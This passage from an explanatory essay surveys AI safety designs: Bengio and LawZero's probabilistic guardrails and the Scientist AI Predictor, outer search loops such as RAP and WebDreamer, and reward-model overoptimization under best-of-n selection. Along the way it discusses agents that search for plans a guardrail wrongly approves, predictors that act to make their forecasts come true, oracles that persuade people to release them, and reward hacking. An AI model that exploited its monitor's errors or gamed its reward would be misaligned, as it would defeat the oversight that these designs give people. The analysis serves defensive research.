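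Over 10,000 games, a guardrail that used the average over theories prevented all explosions when the threshold was strict but allowed many when it was looser. It generally earned less than a guardrail that knew the true string. The guardrail based on the second bound rejected almost every arm when α was near 0 and very few when α was near 1. At values in between, it performed much like the guardrail that used the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The guardrail based on the first bound also rejected most arms, though the experiment violated that bound's assumptions.

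When α was large, the second bound usually underestimated the risk of arms that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. It overestimated the risk mostly for less dangerous arms, so counting how often the estimate was high enough made the guardrail look safer than it was.

A risk threshold for single actions doesn't limit the total risk over many actions. At a threshold of 10% per pull, even the guardrail that knew the true string allowed frequent explosions. If every pull carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls is about 93%.

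A computer can update the weights of 1,024 theories exactly, so the experiment didn't test a learned approximation such as a GFlowNet. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for the errors of such an approximation and how to keep an agent from learning to exploit them.

### Separating claims from facts

Another problem, which LawZero's later work addresses, is that most written data records what people say. A network trained to continue the company's emails learns that people call the folder "duplicates", whether or not the files are the same. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) would therefore rewrite all training data before use, a step they call contextualisation. They would present direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements as factual statements, and everything else as a record that a particular person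 said something at a particular time and place.

For example, an email might become the record "On 3 March, the office manager wrote that the files were duplicates." Whether the files are duplicates is a separate statement, written in the same form as a fact but not known to be true or false. A network called the Predictor estimates the probability that such statements are true. A second network, the Explainer, proposes statements that might explain a record. These must include a statement about whether the recorded claim is true. The system can then average the Predictor's estimates over several sets of these statements.

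Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to learn about facts in this way because one fact can explain many remarks. A difference between the files would explain why the finance team objected to the deletion, why the file sizes don't match and why somebody asked which version was current. Treating each remark separately would require a longer explanation. They present this as an assumption to test, for instance by checking whether answers stay the same when someone paraphrases or translates the question. They specify what contextualisation must achieve but don't give an algorithm for it.

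The 2026 design gives people less of a world model to inspect than the 2025 one. Causal theories still define the ideal answer mathematically, but the Predictor estimates that answer directly, and people read the statements that the Explainer proposes. These statements should be easier to check than network weights, but Bengio and colleagues concede that they could leave out beliefs that the Predictor holds but can't express in words.

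### Rare harms

The different-versions theory shows why a guardrail has to be accurate about unlikely events. The 2026 paper calls a Predictor cautious at level ρ if it is rarely much more confident than the exact posterior. With ρ = 0.02, for example, the Predictor fails on a question if it gives a probability below 0.01 when the posterior gives more than 0.02, such as an estimate of 0.003 for a risk of 0.033.

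Bengio and colleagues prove that the share of questions with such failures approaches zero as training continues. But the proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the kinds of questions it will receive in use, and a sceptic would mainly dispute that assumption. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the Predictor may still be overconfident on rare questions, and recommend wide safety margins and withholding an answer when the approximation is poor.

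As with a verifier, an agent that searches for plans the guardrail will approve could make these rare questions common. Part of Bengio's answer is to make the guardrail at least as capable as the agent it monitors. This would help the guardrail recognise a clever plan, but wouldn't guarantee accurate estimates on questions the agent selected because the guardrail gets them wrong.

### Defining harm

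The 2024 bounds treat harm as a variable that is either 0 or 1. They don't require developers to write a rule for harm, but they do require data that carry information about it. Suppose the file agent's guardrail learns from a complaints log. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the log records harm. While the log works properly, the two make the same predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. If someone tampers with the log, the new entries favour the theory about records.

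A small enough α keeps both theories under consideration until the first failure. If the theory about real harm counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can then block the first attempt at it. However, an α that small also makes the guardrail reject almost everything.

In the 2026 design, people describe the harmful event in ordinary language. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They reply that the definition needn't be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis and isn't a goal the Predictor pursues. The posterior can also cover several interpretations. If "a file somebody needs" might include files the law requires the company to keep, the guardrail can count that possibility towards the risk. But the Predictor isn't guaranteed to find the moral truth when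 people disagree about what is harmful.

### Could a predictor acquire goals?

*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes an older objection that a system that only answers questions can affect the world through its answers, even in perfect isolation, and that a skilled one might persuade people to release it. One remedy in the paper is to limit the system to a short list of safe answers. A guardrail that can only allow or block an action has similarly little room for persuasion, although it could still influence events by choosing which actions to allow.

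A predictor trained for accuracy could have a motive to make its predictions come true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a World Cup player who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly to be proved right. LawZero's remedy is consequence-invariance, a requirement that no part of training depend on the effects of the Predictor's answers. Training uses a fixed dataset and rewards only agreement with the posterior. The rule also covers the choice between trained versions, so developers couldn't choose a version because it led to the fewest complaints when people used it.

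Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability of this:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C · R

Predictors are grouped by how well they score in training. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group under random initialisation, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The argument for a tiny R is that a harm that is hard to bring about requires many coordinated underestimates of risk. Consequence-invariance gives a reason to expect a small C, but the theorem assumes that C is limited rather than proving it. C could still be large if the features that make a network predict well also tended to make it dangerous.

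The theorem covers only harms from such coordinated errors. It excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computation, so it wouldn't cover a guardrail that allowed the deletion because its approximation left out the different-versions theory.

It also excludes deliberate misuse. Someone could turn the Predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. The Predictor therefore screens its own answers by comparing the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it releases nothing. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts their chance of success at 55% and estimates a 30% chance that revealing this would cause harm, so the system withholds the answer.

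### Starting from a pretrained language model

Bengio and colleagues expected language models to be good at proposing theories, because people often write about causes and reasons. Their short-term plan in 2025 was to fine-tune an existing leading model to generate explanatory hypotheses and use it in a guardrail. Their long-term plan was to train a new system from scratch, to avoid the tendency to imitate people and the risks of reinforcement learning. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio said LawZero would use open-source models to train its system, to demonstrate the method before seeking money for training at the scale of leading AI systems.

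The 2026 safety argument applies to the long-term plan, in which the Predictor doesn't start from a pretrained language model, because the guarantees depend on training with contextualised data. Starting from a pretrained model would also undermine the estimate of R, which assumes randomly initialised networks. A network that has already learned to imitate scheming people may need far fewer accidental changes to become dangerous.

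Bengio and colleagues argue that the new training needn't make a model less capable, since contextualised text contains all the original text and a good Predictor could in principle recover next-word predictions from it. They haven't tested this. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announces the safety case, proposes experiments to test the case's assumptions but reports no results. Bengio and colleagues suggest that one could still start from a pretrained language model, fine-tune it with the new objective and contextualised data, and compare its safety and accuracy with those of ordinary models. Such a test could show whether the training helps, but the bound on dangerous Predictors wouldn't automatically apply to the fine-tuned model.

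## Can the missing parts be built around a pretrained model?

If a pretrained model contains no separate objective or planner, engineers can write both in ordinary code around it. The model proposes actions and predicts their results, and a program scores the predictions and chooses an action.

Suppose the file agent works this way. The program prompts the model for options and for the chance that each one loses a file somebody needs, then applies the utilities from the original example. If the model estimates the risk of deleting at 1%, the program deletes, as before. If the company decides that a lost file is ten times as bad, an engineer changes −40 to −400. Deleting then scores 5.9, less than the 8 for archiving, so the program archives instead, and the model needs no retraining.

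### Searching with one model in several roles

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) built an early version of this loop, called RAP, in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*. One language model, LLaMA-33B, proposed steps, predicted their results and helped score them, using a different prompt for each role. A program outside the model ran a Monte Carlo tree search, the kind of search AlphaGo uses.

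One test was Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking up to five blocks. The program listed the legal moves, and the model described how a move would change the stacks. The program scored the move on how probable the model found it and on how many of the goal's conditions the predicted stacks met. To decide which branch to explore next, it picked the move a that maximised

Q(s, a) + w · √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

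Q(s, a) is the current estimate of the reward that follows from move a in state s. N(s) is the number of times the search has visited that state, N(s, a) is the number of times it has tried the move there, and w sets how strongly it favours moves it has rarely tried. At the end of each branch, the program updated Q with the rewards along that branch and started again.

With 20 rounds of search, RAP solved every two-move puzzle, 88% of four-move puzzles and 42% of six-move puzzles. With chain-of-thought prompting, the same model solved 17%, 2% and none. When it wrote ten plans and any correct one counted as a success, it still solved only 23%, 7% and none, so extra attempts alone don't explain RAP's advantage. Some of that advantage may have come from the list of legal moves.

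On school arithmetic problems, the search added much less. Chain of thought answered 29.4% correctly, a majority vote over ten chains 46.8%, and RAP with ten rounds 48.6%. The program had no goal state to compare with, so it relied on the model's evaluation of its own steps. The two tasks differ in other ways, but the results suggest that an outer search helps most when code can check whether the goal has been reached.

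### Simulating a click before making it

A web agent often can't undo an action, such as submitting an order. WebDreamer, which Gu, Zhang and colleagues presented in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024), therefore simulates possible actions before choosing one. A language model generates several actions and discards those it classifies as irrelevant. For each remaining action, a model briefly describes how the page would change. GPT-4o rates the predicted result as completing the task (1), on track (0.5) or wrong (0). The program averages several ratings for each action, carries out the action with the highest average and repeats the process on the new page.

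The table gives the share of tasks completed on three benchmarks, depending on which model made the predictions.

| Method | VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulation | 17.6% | 26% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o predicts | 23.6% | 37% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B predicts | 17.2% | 31% | 19.2% |
| Dreamer-7B predicts | 21.9% | 35% | 24.0% |
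| Tree search on the site itself | 26.2% | – | – |

With GPT-4o, the gains are 14, 11 and 5 extra tasks, so the smallest could easily be luck. Dreamer-7B is Qwen2-VL-7B trained further on 3.1 million recorded web actions, which made it nearly as useful as GPT-4o. Searching the site itself worked slightly better but took about four times as long and requires a test site that engineers can reset.

The predictions contributed to these gains, since performance improved only a little when GPT-4o rated the actions without simulating them. Looking two or three steps ahead worked less well than looking one step ahead, because the model generated convenient next actions that the predicted page didn't offer. Every plan then looked roughly right, so the ratings no longer separated good plans from bad ones.

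Later systems change parts of the loop. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, SimuRA scores actions using written summaries of the situation and consistently outperforms agents that browse without simulating. Another system, from 2025, has the language model predict within a set of explicit rules, and it reached the highest reported success rate on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) also uses predictions to help write the candidate plans. *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) simulates calls to software tools, then has either a language model or a fixed search algorithm pick the plan. But an agent with access to a simulator won't necessarily use it well, as the title of *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) indicates.

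### Separate by construction

In his 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun proposes building the agent from separate modules from the start. A world model predicts the results of possible action sequences. A cost module scores the predicted states, using a hard-wired part that training can't change and a learned critic that estimates future costs. An actor searches for the sequence with the lowest predicted cost.

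Researchers at Meta tested part of this design in 2025 with V-JEPA 2. They trained a network on over a million hours of video, then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The system planned arm movements by predicting the state each would produce and checking how close it came to a photograph of the goal. It picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new surroundings in 65% to 80% of attempts.

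An engineer can easily replace this objective by supplying another photograph. But the tasks were short, and a picture could define success completely. LeCun's design has the separate parts that a language model lacks, but its predictions are lists of numbers in a learned representation, which are harder to inspect than the sentences a language model produces in WebDreamer.

### What the outer objective governs

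The outer objective can only rank the options it receives. This hardly matters in Blocksworld, where the program lists every legal move, but in an office the model has to suggest the options. If it never suggests asking the finance team, the program can't choose that option, however much utility the company assigns to it. A model with a strong tendency to delete could offer only "delete now" and "delete tonight", and the program would pick the better of the two.

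The separate roles may also fail together. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, points out that in RAP the same model is the policy, the world model and the source of rewards. Suppose the file agent's model proposes a harmful deletion 10% of the time, fails to predict the harm 10% of the time, and gives a harmful result a good score 10% of the time. All three errors occur together in one decision in a thousand if they are independent, but in one in ten if they all come from the false belief that files with the same name are duplicates.

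Two of RAP's rewards make this problem worse. One is the probability the model gives to an action, so the search partly favors actions the model was already likely to choose. Hao and colleagues found this reward essential for planning in Blocksworld. The other, used for arithmetic, measures how often the model's sampled answers agree, so a model that makes the same mistake every time gets the highest score.

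Using different networks for different roles helps only if they make different mistakes. Dreamer-7B has its own weights, but it learned from descriptions written by another language model, Qwen2-VL-72B, and may have learned that model's mistakes. Real outcomes are a better check. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), an unmodified language model predicts the results of research proposals, and the system adds the actual results of a few top-rated proposals to the records the model consults. This tests the predictions in which the search is most likely to have exploited an error. The file agent could similarly try the most promising deletions on a copy of the drive, but that would still not show who needs the files.

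Developers also have a reason to remove the search later. WebDreamer took two to three times as long per task as an agent that acted directly. Developers can avoid this delay by training the model on what the search found, which amortises the search. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) trains a language model to look ahead as part of its own policy, and other researchers have used a language model's predicted outcomes as rewards for reinforcement learning. AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant, performed as well with its search turned off.

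After such training, changing the outer objective has less effect even if the search stays in place. Suppose training on the old objective makes the file agent's model suggest archiving one time in a hundred instead of one time in ten. The chance that at least one of five independent suggestions is to archive then falls from 41% to 5%. An engineer can still raise the utility of archiving, but the program will rarely have the chance to choose it.

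### Selecting against an imperfect reward model

Many objectives, such as being helpful, are too vague to write as code, so developers often use a reward model instead. The simplest outer search, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and returns the one the reward model scores highest.

This changes the model's behaviour by a limited amount. Let u be the fraction of the model's possible answers that score lower than a given answer. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n·u^(n−1), provided no two answers have the same score. The KL divergence between the two distributions is

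KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this is about 1.84 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound in general. The true value can be much lower when there are few possible answers. If the file agent archives 10% of the time, a reward model that always favours archiving can move the agent's policy by at most log 10, or 2.3 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 for n = 1,000.

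Best-of-n sampling also can't make any kind of answer more than n times as likely as it is in a single sample, however bad the reward model is. With n = 16, a disastrous answer that the model writes once in a million attempts will appear at most 16 times in a million. A search that builds plans step by step, or a model trained on the reward, has no such simple limit.

Within these limits, stronger selection can still make answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgment. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. As they selected harder for the proxy's score, the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed the curve

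R(d) = d · (α − β·d), where d = √KL

α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With the invented values α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at about 148 samples, but 16 samples already achieve 90% of the possible gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

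Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in the gold score to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. A proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Random noise in the proxy doesn't fully explain the decline. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selection would partly favor answers whose noise happened to be high, but the gold score would still rise on average. Larger proxies delayed the decline.

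Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found the same pattern with correctness as the true measure. With a small Llama model, best-of-n accuracy on school arithmetic peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On a set of harder reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. They then trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. Large prediction errors mark unusual answers, so they reduced the reward in proportion to the error. Accuracy on the arithmetic problems then peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at n = 512. On the harder problems, the penalty alone worked better than combining it with the reward model, which suggests that the reward model made the selection of answers worse there.

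The decline isn't inevitable. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that as n grows, the true reward under best-of-n rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction exactly once. Developers can look for the best n, but they need some true ratings to find it.

More training data for the reward model also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the average gain in true reward:

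gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

σ is the spread of the true rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further selection can't raise the limit. To make twice as much divergence worthwhile, developers would need roughly the square of the relevant data. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the best achievable gain grew in line with √(log M), which increases by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

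The problem also occurs when the model is trained on the reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods such as DPO that have no separate reward model. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reinforcement learning on an imperfect reward steadily raised that reward while an independent measure of quality fell. With a separate reward model, developers can at least reduce n or correct the scores while the system is in use.

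### What the outer structure restores

An outer program restores an editable objective if every action has to pass through it. The file agent's model must therefore have no way to run the commands it suggests. Its suggestions also have to include acceptable options, and the developers must not have trained it heavily on the old objective. Editing the objective is most dependable when code calculates the score, such as by counting the remaining files. WebDreamer's objective is a written instruction, so anyone can change it, but a language model still interprets the new instruction.

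The predictions are readable if they are in words, and they explain the choice better than an ordinary chain of thought if the scorer sees nothing else. An operator could then correct a prediction and watch the decision change. But an accurate prediction can still omit something important. Gu and colleagues trained Dreamer-7B to describe mainly the changes relevant to the task, which removed distracting detail. A similar simulator for a file agent might predict that deleting a folder frees two gigabytes but omit the loss of the finance team's spreadsheet, leaving the scorer no basis for rejecting the deletion.

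Engineers could prove properties only of the parts written as ordinary code. For example, they could prove that the program always picks the highest-scoring option, or that it never runs a command on a forbidden list. They couldn't prove that the chosen action is safe, because its score depends on a neural network's prediction. Proving something about an action's consequences would require a world model written as a program.
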